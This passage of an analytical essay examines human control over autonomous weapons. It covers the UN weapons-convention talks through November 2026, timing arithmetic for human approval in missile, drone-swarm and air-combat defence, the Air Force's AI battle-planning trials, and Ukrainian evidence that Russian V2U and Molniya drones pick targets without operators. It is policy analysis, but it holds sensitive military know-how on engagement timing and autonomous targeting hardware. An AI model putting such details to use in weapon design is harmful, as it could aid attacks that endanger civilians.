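CNAS, the think tank Work had once run, had already suggested a way to draw the line. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argued that a ban based on what machines could do at the time made little sense, because machines improve and might one day spare civilians. It proposed fixing the human's role instead. People should have enough information about the weapon, the target and the situation, and enough time, to judge that an attack is lawful, and they should be able to stop when it no longer is. They would not have to watch every weapon live, which nobody does with a cruise missile, but they would have to limit a weapon's freedom so that a failure could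 not become a catastrophe. CNAS later published seven principles by Work on using autonomous functions while preserving human judgement. These partly answer Russell, although they are written for armed forces and are not treaty language.

Work did not oppose every mutual limit. In the same speech in which he attacked the campaign, he said the United States needed to work with Russia and China so that none of them built a "destabilizing" AI system.

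### Talks under the weapons convention

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before anyone had used them in battle, and supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite this as a precedent. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

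In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair revised the draft, known as the "rolling text", from one session to the next. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to "move ahead towards negotiations", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks national positions. The Cove notes that the 42 also favour "meaningful human control", whereas the Pentagon's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Australia, an American ally, did not sign the statement. By September 2026, 76 states had backed negotiations based on the text, including 70 members of the convention, more than half of its membership.

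The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. No country has a veto there, but the resolutions are not binding. Russia and India were among four countries that voted against the first resolution, and China abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In December 2024 the Assembly adopted another by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia again voted against it and China again abstained, Human Rights Watch reported. The United States supported both resolutions but joined Russia in voting against the next one in 2025, which passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In 2026, 163 countries voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots.

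Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, though none of them had a year earlier. This fits the stag hunt well. All six are near Russia, and Ukraine was fighting it. They have the most to lose if they keep humans in control and Russia does not, so they would need the most confidence in Russia before giving anything up. Other motives may have played a part.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

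The experts' mandate ran out in 2026, and the convention's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, had to decide what came next. In early September the experts had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) described as a first step towards treaty talks. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the delegates for an instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

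Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations and finishing them within a year. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda, which pushed much of the work into informal meetings, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Democracies were on both sides of the dispute, and France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

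The fullest account of how the text changed comes from Magnus Løvold of the group Lex International, who advocates a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that a clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every working part of the plan was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. The "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

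The members agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus, with an expert group due to report in 2028, but made no commitment that the result will be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Løvold argues that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, because either can veto the next step. Reports of Russian and American opposition support him, although by his own account it was Russia that refused the last compromise.

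A country that expects to win with autonomous weapons will block a treaty, and so will one that would gladly give them up but expects others to cheat. We therefore can't tell from these positions which of these situations governments think they are in. Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised it to accept negotiations of any kind. The American government has preferred to leave controls to each state under existing law, which lets it keep the decision with a human without promising to.

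By 2019 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons while reserving the right to develop and build them. Critics see this as an attempt to get the benefits of both positions, and they may be right, but it also closely resembles conditional restraint. A country that builds such weapons and promises not to use them can drop the promise as soon as a rival does. China gives up little by making this promise, and a rival cannot verify before a war that China will keep it.

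Countries that want binding rules could now leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as others did in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. Most countries belong to that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers might still stigmatize the weapons and slow the spread of cheap drones, but it would give Washington and Beijing no new reason to trust each other.

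### A promise about nuclear weapons

The two governments have reached one understanding. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The one-sentence statement is not legally binding and sets up no inspections, and Russia is not part of it.

The agreement was possible because nuclear use is about as close to the harmony game as real weapons get. A country whose missile submarines would survive an attack can take time over its reply, so software that launched by itself would save minutes of little value and add a risk of destroying both countries by mistake. Neither side gives up much by keeping a human in control, even if it suspects the other of cheating. For the same reason, the agreement is weak evidence about whether the two could make a similar promise on drones or missile defence, where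 seconds may matter.

The promise made in Lima covers the decision but not the steps that lead up to it. An officer who struck first on a computer's advice, the danger Work described in 2019, would technically have kept human control. In November 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against a broader General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which passed a committee by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American vote doesn't withdraw the Lima promise, but it suggests Washington was unwilling to extend it through the United Nations.

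The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on the conduct of their warships at sea is a better model for weapons whose software nobody can inspect. Among its rules was one against simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and each crew could see whether the other was complying. A similar rule could require armed drone boats to stay a fixed distance from another navy's crewed ships in peacetime. A captain could check this on radar without knowing whether a person or a program was steering the boat.

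## How much time a human decision costs

If only one country keeps human control, its disadvantage depends partly on how much later its forces fire. That delay means little by itself, because sensors also need time to find a target, weapons to fly, and messages to reach someone who can act on them. Subtracting those times from the time available for a task gives the time a person has to decide, which is a few seconds in some fights and hours in others.

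### A missile over the horizon

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar cannot detect a missile skimming the sea until it comes over the horizon. The maximum detection distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√*r* + √*m*), where *r* is the height of the radar and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above it, that is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres.

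Suppose the captain wants to hit the missile 10 kilometres out. The missile travels 17.6 kilometres from the horizon to that point. An interceptor flying at 900 metres a second needs 11 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch at least 11 seconds before the missile reaches it. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 59 seconds, which leaves the crew 48 seconds to launch. At 900 metres a second, it takes just under 20 seconds and leaves them about 8.

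Those eight seconds have to cover detection as well as the decision. If the radar takes four seconds to confirm a missile and work out its course, the officer has about four left, barely more than the three that ARI thinks people need to form a minimal picture of the situation. Against the slower missile, the same radar leaves 44 seconds, which is enough to check whether a friendly aircraft is due from that direction. In practice, the officer would have less time in both cases, because an interceptor needs time to leave its launcher and pick up speed.

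The navy can lengthen these times by watching from higher up. For an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the same missile comes over the horizon about 235 kilometres away.

| Missile speed | Crew's time with a radar on the mast | Crew's time with a radar aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres a second | 48 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 900 metres a second | 8 seconds | 4 minutes |

The right-hand column is a best case, because a radar may not pick out something so small against the waves from so far away. The navy would also need enough aircraft to keep one in the air day and night, and the enemy would try to shoot it down. But in principle the navy can give the crew several minutes by paying for these aircraft.

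The human delay does more harm if the first interceptor misses. If the fast missile gets past the 10-kilometre point and the crew takes another eight seconds to approve a second shot, the missile is 2.8 kilometres away at launch. The second interceptor meets it at 1.4 kilometres, where the wreckage could still hit the ship. If software fired again after two seconds, the interceptor would meet the missile at about 4 kilometres. The crew can get the same result and still make the decision by approving both shots together.

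A captain who expects fast missiles can also put the ship's guns in automatic mode beforehand. He then makes the human decision earlier, when he judges that an attack is likely and that nothing friendly will come in low and fast. He may be wrong about either, but he has more than eight seconds to decide.

### Twenty drones in one minute

A large number of targets can overwhelm a crew even when each one is slow. Suppose twenty drones approach a base, the defenders have 60 seconds to deal with them all, and an operator takes eight seconds to look at each one and approve the shot. Approving all twenty shots would take 160 seconds. The operator has time to approve only seven, and the other thirteen drones get through before anyone has decided whether to shoot at them.

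Whether removing the operator would solve this depends on the weapon. If the base has a single laser that needs five seconds to burn through each drone, it can destroy only twelve in a minute, even if no one has to approve the shots. Removing the operator would stop five more drones but still let eight through. Three operators sharing the approvals would do just as well, because together they could approve a drone every 2.7 seconds, faster than the laser could destroy one. With several lasers, approvals would again be the slow step, and the base would need a larger crew or a different kind of approval.

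An officer could instead look at the radar picture, recognise the swarm and approve an attack on all of it with a single decision. Even if this took him 20 seconds, he would need only one eighth of the time that twenty separate approvals take, and a hundred drones would take him no longer than twenty. Under the Pentagon's definitions the defence would probably still be semi-autonomous, because the operator has selected a specific target group.

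The officer could instead decide before any drones appear, by allowing the laser to fire at anything small, low and slow that enters a given sector during the next five minutes. The software then selects the targets, so the laser is an autonomous weapon system, with a human on the loop if the officer keeps watching. This decision takes no time during the attack, but the laser may shoot at something nobody expected, such as a rescue drone or a light aircraft.

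When a person gives a weapon permission to fire in advance, the risk of hitting an innocent aircraft depends mostly on the limits of that permission. If an innocent aircraft of the same size and speed as the target strays into the sector once an hour on average, the chance of at least one during a five-minute permission is about 8 per cent. Over an hour it is 63 per cent, and over an eight-hour watch it is almost certain. A wider sector raises the risk in the same way. A short permission covering a small area therefore keeps much of the value of a human decision, while the same permission left on all night keeps very little. Officials are usually right that people cannot approve every shot in a swarm attack, but people can still limit when and where a weapon may fire.

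### Ninety seconds after launch

The same calculation applies to the 90 seconds Michael described for hitting a hypersonic missile from orbit. In the earlier illustration, detection took 25 seconds and the interceptor's flight took 50, which left 15 seconds for a human decision.

Governments could settle much of the question before any launch. The president could decide whether, and under what circumstances, the United States would shoot at a missile still over or near China. Officials could limit that permission to a few days of high tension and to a list of launch sites that leaves out the ones China uses for satellites. Engineers could specify what a track has to look like before the system treats it as an attack.

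Two questions remain when the weapon is about to fire. One is whether the flame the sensors have detected comes from a missile of the expected kind, which software can probably judge better than an officer looking at a screen. The other is whether the facts behind the permission to fire still hold. The crisis may have eased an hour ago, or China may just have announced a test. An officer could use 15 seconds to stop the shot for such a reason, but only if the news had already reached him. Neither he nor the software could be sure where the missile was going, because so early in its flight it could still reach many places.

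Without the 15 seconds for a human decision, the interceptor could fly for 65 seconds instead of 50, and at 6 kilometres a second it would reach 390 kilometres instead of 300. The area that one interceptor covers grows with the square of its reach, so each would cover about 70 per cent more. Keeping the human decision would therefore require roughly 70 per cent more interceptors in orbit for the same protection. Whether a chance to stop a mistake justifies such a large increase depends on how likely the mistake is and how bad it would be.

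### Software against fighter pilots

Air combat has produced the most direct tests of machines against people. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16s. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then fought a human pilot, who flew in a virtual-reality simulator, and won five fights in a row (DARPA, 2020). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* identifies him as an Air National Guard pilot, call sign "Banger", who had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

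Aviation Today (2020) reported that the program had perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which a pilot in a real fight has to work out from glimpses and instruments. The result showed how well software can fly and aim when given this information. In Boyd's terms, the test covered deciding and acting, but not observing and orienting.

The Air Force then tested AI in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 in which Kendall later rode. It flew its first AI-controlled dogfight in September 2023. By May 2024 it had made about two dozen AI-controlled flights, and some versions of the software were beating human pilots, Fortune reported. The flights still left out much of what makes combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors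 or face jamming or uncooperative opponents.

Engineers have since made some progress on the sensor problem. Kohler reports in an Air Force release that in April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor on the X-62A to steer the jet and intercept another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) counted 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in one of that spring's experiments. In February, Lockheed Martin had announced that its software had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the same jet, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026). *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), published in a Greek aviation magazine, reports that on 26 October AI software flew two uncrewed FQ-44A jets in coordinated air-combat manoeuvres over Nevada. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described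 mock dogfights by AI within visual range as routine.

Fighting at longer range, where pilots shoot at aircraft they cannot see, is less settled. In May and June 2025 the Swedish company Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, and on the third flight set it against a Gripen D with a human crew. According to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025), the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and in some runs cut off data from a radar aircraft. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and told the pilot when to fire a simulated missile. Saab's chief innovation officer, a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would win against such an opponent.

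By November 2026 Saab had flown its own AI agents on the Gripen E in long-range trials (Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*). Neither account gives win and loss totals. DARPA (2026) reported in July that AI was flying a standard F-16, with a pilot on board who could switch it off. The programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of war.

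Together these trials make a strong case for letting software fly the aircraft, since a person cannot approve every turn in a dogfight. Like Kendall's flight, they provide much less evidence about the decision to fire. Saab's 2025 flights are the most useful on that question because software flew the aircraft while a human decided whether to fire.

How much the delay for the pilot's approval matters depends on the range. Two fighters flying towards each other at 300 metres a second close at 600, so a pilot who takes three seconds to respond to the cue fires from 1.8 kilometres nearer. At a range of 60 kilometres that is 3 per cent of the distance, which will rarely decide the fight. At 3 kilometres it is more than half, and in a turning fight the chance of a shot may last only a second or two, so a pilot who took three seconds to approve it would miss it.

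But the pilot can decide that an aircraft is hostile before the turning starts and let the software choose when to shoot. This would still count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and in a duel it adds no delay. It becomes harder when a dozen aircraft from both sides mix together and the software has to keep track of which one the pilot selected, or when a new one appears. These are the cases where removing the human would give a real advantage in air combat, and the published trials have hardly tested them.

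### Planning an attack in seconds

Most military decisions resemble office work with maps and radios more than a dogfight. The US Air Force has been testing AI on that kind of work since 2025, in experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, companies and military programmers spent two weeks in Las Vegas building planning software, and then crews using it were compared with crews without it.

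Six companies and one military team took part in DASH 2, a July 2025 experiment in choosing weapons for targets that had already been identified. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people did alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy the department called on par with humans.

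Published figures for the speed-up differ. DefenseScoop quoted Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, as saying that the machines were 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told reporters that staff officers took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used his figures to calculate a 400-fold advantage per plan. Comparing the time each side took to produce its whole set gives a 120-fold advantage. The software was clearly much faster, but none of these numbers deserves much weight on its own.

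Claude added that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. That seems to contradict the official claim about accuracy, though both could be true if the human plans also had faults.

In DASH 3, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce detailed plans that included supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically needed about 19 minutes, and that evaluators judged only 48 per cent of their plans viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable. The organisers observed no "hallucinations", meaning false or irrelevant output from the AI.

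This is the best evidence that faster plans can also be better, but it has limits. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool, and the official account gives none for the others. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 was therefore poorly suited to catching the kind of mistake that Claude had described two months after DASH 2. The software also did not face an enemy feeding it false information. One operator, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point for a person to finish.

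For the Terminator conundrum, it matters that the time was saved in making the plan, not in approving it. If an officer spends two minutes checking what the software proposes, the whole process takes about three minutes instead of 19. Skipping the check would cut it to one minute, so the force saves 16 of the possible 18 minutes while keeping the officer's check.

The calculation changes if the software produces more solutions than people can read. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes per problem. In practice he looks at the few that the software ranks highest, which saves time only because it leaves most of the choosing to the software.

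In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of the steps in a larger experiment called MASH, which went from a target to a full plan of attack. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could finish five or six in that time with the tool (Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one officer's account, and his team had also had a week of practice. DefenseScoop reported in July that the Air Force was still analysing the data, though Ohlund said the early trends showed much faster decisions.

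Sochia's figures show how the human share of planning time grows as software improves. If a commander takes one minute to approve a plan that took 55 minutes to make, the approval is about 2 per cent of the total. When the plan takes 10 minutes, it is 9 per cent. If the software ever makes the plan in one minute, the approval will be half the total. So Kendall's warning may later come true for planning, though it isn't true now. The Air Force seems less interested in speed than it was. Henley's official account of its next experiment, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains no speed figures and quotes Ohlund as saying that the future "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". He wanted to give crews ambiguous problems in which every choice had a drawback.

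### What else slows the kill chain

Faster planning helps only if planning is what delays the attack. In the American hunt for Iraqi Scud missile launchers in 1991, the main problem was finding the target. Aircrews saw the plume of a launch 42 times but located the launcher well enough to drop a weapon only eight times. An instant decision to fire would have made no difference in the other 34 cases, usually because the crew had driven off or hidden the launcher by the time the aircraft arrived.

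In April 2003, the Americans bombed a building in Baghdad about 45 minutes after a tip that Saddam Hussein was there. That was fast for the time. The bomber crew dropped four bombs only about 12 minutes after receiving the coordinates. Most of the 45 minutes went to passing on and checking the tip, and that was the part that failed. Saddam was not in the building, and the bombs killed civilians.

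Moving information between systems is still a large source of delay. The CSIS paper by Bondar and Mande reports that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each build their own version of the same network, and that drone makers' control software works only with their own drones. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, told senators that Ukraine's Delta connects every drone, sensor and weapon in one network, and contrasted it with the fragmented American systems. In May 2026 the Army held a programming sprint in Colorado to make its suppliers' equipment exchange data. If an officer has to copy a target's position from one screen to another, or telephone someone who can see it, connecting the systems saves more time than removing the person who approves the strike.

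Software for the later steps needs the same data. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported that industry experts and officers at a 2025 conference stressed how much data, equipment and trained staff AI planning requires. The DASH tools began with clean, unclassified data that the organisers had prepared. A real headquarters would first have to collect its data from units whose radios the enemy was jamming.

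Decisions are also delayed when they need a senior officer's approval. Ohlund pointed out that an Air Force battle manager can't order a cyber-attack or the use of a satellite, so he prepares the options for a general who can. Faster software gets the options to the general sooner, but the general may be asleep or dealing with something else. A military could shorten this delay by letting lower-ranking officers approve certain attacks, which would still leave the decision to a human.

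The delay that legal review adds depends on whether the target moves. For a fixed building, lawyers can finish before the aircraft takes off, so the review adds nothing to the time between finding the target and hitting it. For a launcher on a moving truck, a lawyer has to work while the truck drives, so the review adds to that time. The published DASH figures measure how long people and software took to make plans and exclude the time lawyers or commanders then took to approve them. In The Cove's imagined 2.47 am strike, the officer's decision took less than one five-hundredth of the time the analysts had spent. When the proportions are like that, removing the final decision saves the least time.

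The Iran campaign of 2026 is the largest real case so far. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used an Anthropic AI model through Maven, and argues that AI is now central to American warfighting. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that such systems, which mostly help people process data, significantly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes. This happened while people were still approving the attacks. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, also writes that the extra speed did not lead to strategic success. Hitting more targets a day helps only if they are the right targets and the enemy cannot replace them.

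### Why Ukraine supports the argument only in part

People who want to remove human control often cite the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. The war has created pressure for autonomy, but mostly because of jamming and staffing problems.

When jamming cuts a drone off from its operator, it does not matter how long a human takes to decide, because the decision cannot reach the drone. Software that chooses the target then allows an attack that would not otherwise have happened, rather than speeding one up by a few seconds.

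Bondar and Mande count three to six people behind each small drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to strike. Removing the commander's decision would save one person per drone, so a hundred simultaneous attacks would need 200 to 500 people instead of 300 to 600. Automating the flying and the preparation would save far more people, and the commander could still decide whether to strike.

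Human approval also seems to take little time compared with the flight. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to reach a target 10 kilometres away. A ten-second decision adds less than 3 per cent to that, and the commander can often decide while the drone is on its way. Large Russian attack drones of the Shahed type cruise at about 50 metres a second, so they take more than three minutes to cover the same distance, which gives a person time to decide whether to shoot down a single one.

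Speed does matter in Ukraine when many drones arrive together. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, by Bondar and Mande's count, or roughly 170 a day. An air-defence crew that meets thirty of them at once faces the same queue as the operator at the base with the laser. If each approval takes eight seconds, the crew reaches a decision on the last drone after four minutes, which is longer than the drone needs to fly 10 kilometres. The remedies are also the same: more operators, one approval for the whole group, or permission for the weapon to fire by itself within a small area for a short time.

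## Whether Russia and China have removed the human

Under conditional restraint, a government should keep human control of its weapons until its adversaries gain an advantage by giving up theirs. To follow this policy, the United States has to know whether Russia or China has built weapons that can choose their own targets, whether commanders allow it, and whether the weapons fight better as a result. Russia has very probably built such weapons and used them in Ukraine, though nobody has shown that they work better than human-piloted drones. Outsiders know much less about China.

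### The V2U

The clearest case is the V2U, a small, catapult-launched Russian drone with a warhead of about three kilograms. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, first noticed it at a public display in Kazan, Russia, in September 2024. Russia's first known use of it in combat was in February 2025. That June, HUR said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". It runs on a Jetson Orin, a commercial computer module from the American company Nvidia. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated in mid-May that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

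The drones that Ukraine recovered in those months carried a modem for the mobile phone network, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider, so an operator could look through the camera and steer by hand. It was therefore unclear whether the drones hunted for targets on their own or only continued on their own when the link failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet*, from the same month as HUR's announcement, argued that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

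The evidence became stronger that autumn. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other communication link. Nobody could have approved or stopped an attack by these later drones after launch. The missing radio doesn't by itself show that a drone chooses what to hit, since a missile flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. But the V2U reportedly also runs YOLOv5, a freely available program that finds and labels objects in images, which would be of little use to a drone that only had to reach fixed coordinates.

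In September 2026, Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelensky, said he had found labels including "tank", "car", "railway" and "locomotive" in data from downed Russian drones. The Russian state broadcaster RT quoted the interview at length (*«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, 2026). He said an operator could tell such a drone to find a railway, follow it and attack the locomotive of any train it met. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon system by the Pentagon's definition, because the operator chooses a type of target and the drone selects the individual target.

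He also said that most of the data he recovers is encrypted. The growth in the V2U's storage, from 128 gigabytes to as much as four terabytes, is weak evidence for his claim that its neural networks were growing. A YOLOv5 model takes up less than one gigabyte, and HUR thought the drive held pictures of the terrain for navigation.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, including the technical analysis behind the CSIS paper. Ukrainian officials have reasons to make Russian weapons sound alarming, such as persuading Western governments to do more to keep chips out of Russia. But Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, also admitted that Ukraine had fallen behind, which he had little reason to invent. RT's agreement adds almost no support, because Russian state media benefit from the same claim.

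The V2U's best-known attack is weaker evidence than it looks. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported, seven of the drones circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived on vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. CSIS says they departed from their planned mission by themselves. But captured V2Us still had modems at that time, so an operator may have been watching and chosen the crowd. If the software chose, Long War Journal suggests that either it could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers had programmed it to attack civilian vehicles, which soldiers on both sides often use. Beskrestnov's later remark that Russian networks had learned to recognize the parcel company Nova Poshta makes the second explanation more likely.

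### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 about six Molniya drones, a cheap model made largely of foam and plywood, attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, in The New York Times, reported that Ukrainian commanders, investigators and drone experts believed no human had piloted it. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same report. Investigators again found a Jetson Orin inside, which the Russians had not encrypted this time. They said they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of target the drone had learned to attack, such as propane tanks.

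Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs showed its module, but the photographs were of two other drones, which had come down without exploding. The only public evidence about the drone that killed three people is the account of the Ukrainians who examined the wreckage.

The drone is harder to place in the Pentagon's categories than the headlines suggested. People had programmed it to fly to that station, where it was meant to choose what to hit, probably the propane tanks. If the station was the target, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous, because it only picked an aiming point on something a person had selected. If it would also have attacked a propane tank it passed on the way, it was an autonomous weapon system. Either way, nobody could stop it after launch. But requiring a human decision would not have saved the victims, since a person had already decided to attack a petrol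 station.

The attack is also poor evidence that Russia gained anything, because the drone flew into a wall before it reached the tanks. Removing the radio does have one advantage, since it leaves the enemy no signal to jam. But nobody has published figures comparing how often these drones and piloted ones hit their targets, so the second half of conditional restraint, that the adversary *gains* by removing the human, remains unproved.

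### Two meanings of "fully autonomous"

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Mande, says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but also that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true because they use different standards. In the paper, end-to-end edge autonomy means that a person gives the drone only a goal, and software on the drone itself, rather than at a headquarters, plans the route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies a target and decides how to strike.

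The V2U falls short of that. People decide where to send it, load images of the ground and choose in advance which kinds of object it should look for, and it can attack in only one way. But if the Ukrainian findings are right, it selects an object of one of those kinds and dives into it without human approval, which is all the Pentagon's definition requires. CSIS's study of Russia calls this "functional independence at the tactical edge". It says only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, which is a more cautious claim than Bondar and Mande's.

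By the Pentagon's definition, the V2U is no more autonomous than the Harpy was in the early 1990s. But the Harpy homes in on radar transmissions, which a family car does not give off, while the V2U looks for shapes that resemble the vehicles in its training pictures and could mistake a family car for a target. The V2U is the kind of learning weapon that worried Selva in 2016.

A person still chooses the target for most Russian drones. CSIS counts about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, and about 400 of the Lancet, which costs far more. The operator of a standard Molniya locked on to an object, and if the signal failed, simple machine vision kept the drone pointed at the object without recognising what it was. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia ten months later belonged to the same family but had a better computer and no antenna. An observer could not easily have told the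 two kinds apart in flight.

News reports often blur the difference between drones that navigate autonomously and drones that select their own targets. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December 2026, but that only some Russian designs can also select targets. A Ukrainian study, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), explains that the two tasks need different hardware. A computer the size of a credit card can steer a drone by comparing its camera picture with stored images, as Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s, but detecting and classifying targets takes a more powerful module such as the Jetson Orin. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that Russia now puts that module in several types of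 weapon.

Molfar explains Russia's motives in terms of communications and cost, and does not mention reaction time. To hit a moving target far behind the front, an operator needs a long-distance radio link, which takes a satellite network like Starlink or a complicated chain of relays. A drone that finds its own targets needs neither. Molfar also argues that the drones are so cheap that large numbers would make up for software that is wrong a quarter of the time. American forces that still had their satellite links would have much less reason to copy this, and the speed argument does not give them a reason to.

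### What Chinese officials say and what the army displays

Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said on 11 March 2026 that all relevant weapon systems must stay under human control. He warned that giving algorithms power over life and death could one day make the world of *The Terminator* real. China Daily (2026) reports that he was answering a question about American demands that AI companies allow unrestricted military use. Because he was criticising a rival, his remarks are weak evidence of how China operates its own weapons.

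The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has taken a similar position in its newspaper, PLA Daily. One article said that even autonomous missile defences typically leave the final decision to human operators, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), but it was discussing advanced systems in general, not the settings on Chinese ships. The newspaper preferred a model in which humans plan and AI executes, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). China can endorse this model and still own weapons that pick their own targets, such as the Harpies it bought long ago. An officer who sends a Harpy to search an area has made a plan, and the Harpy executes it by choosing a radar.

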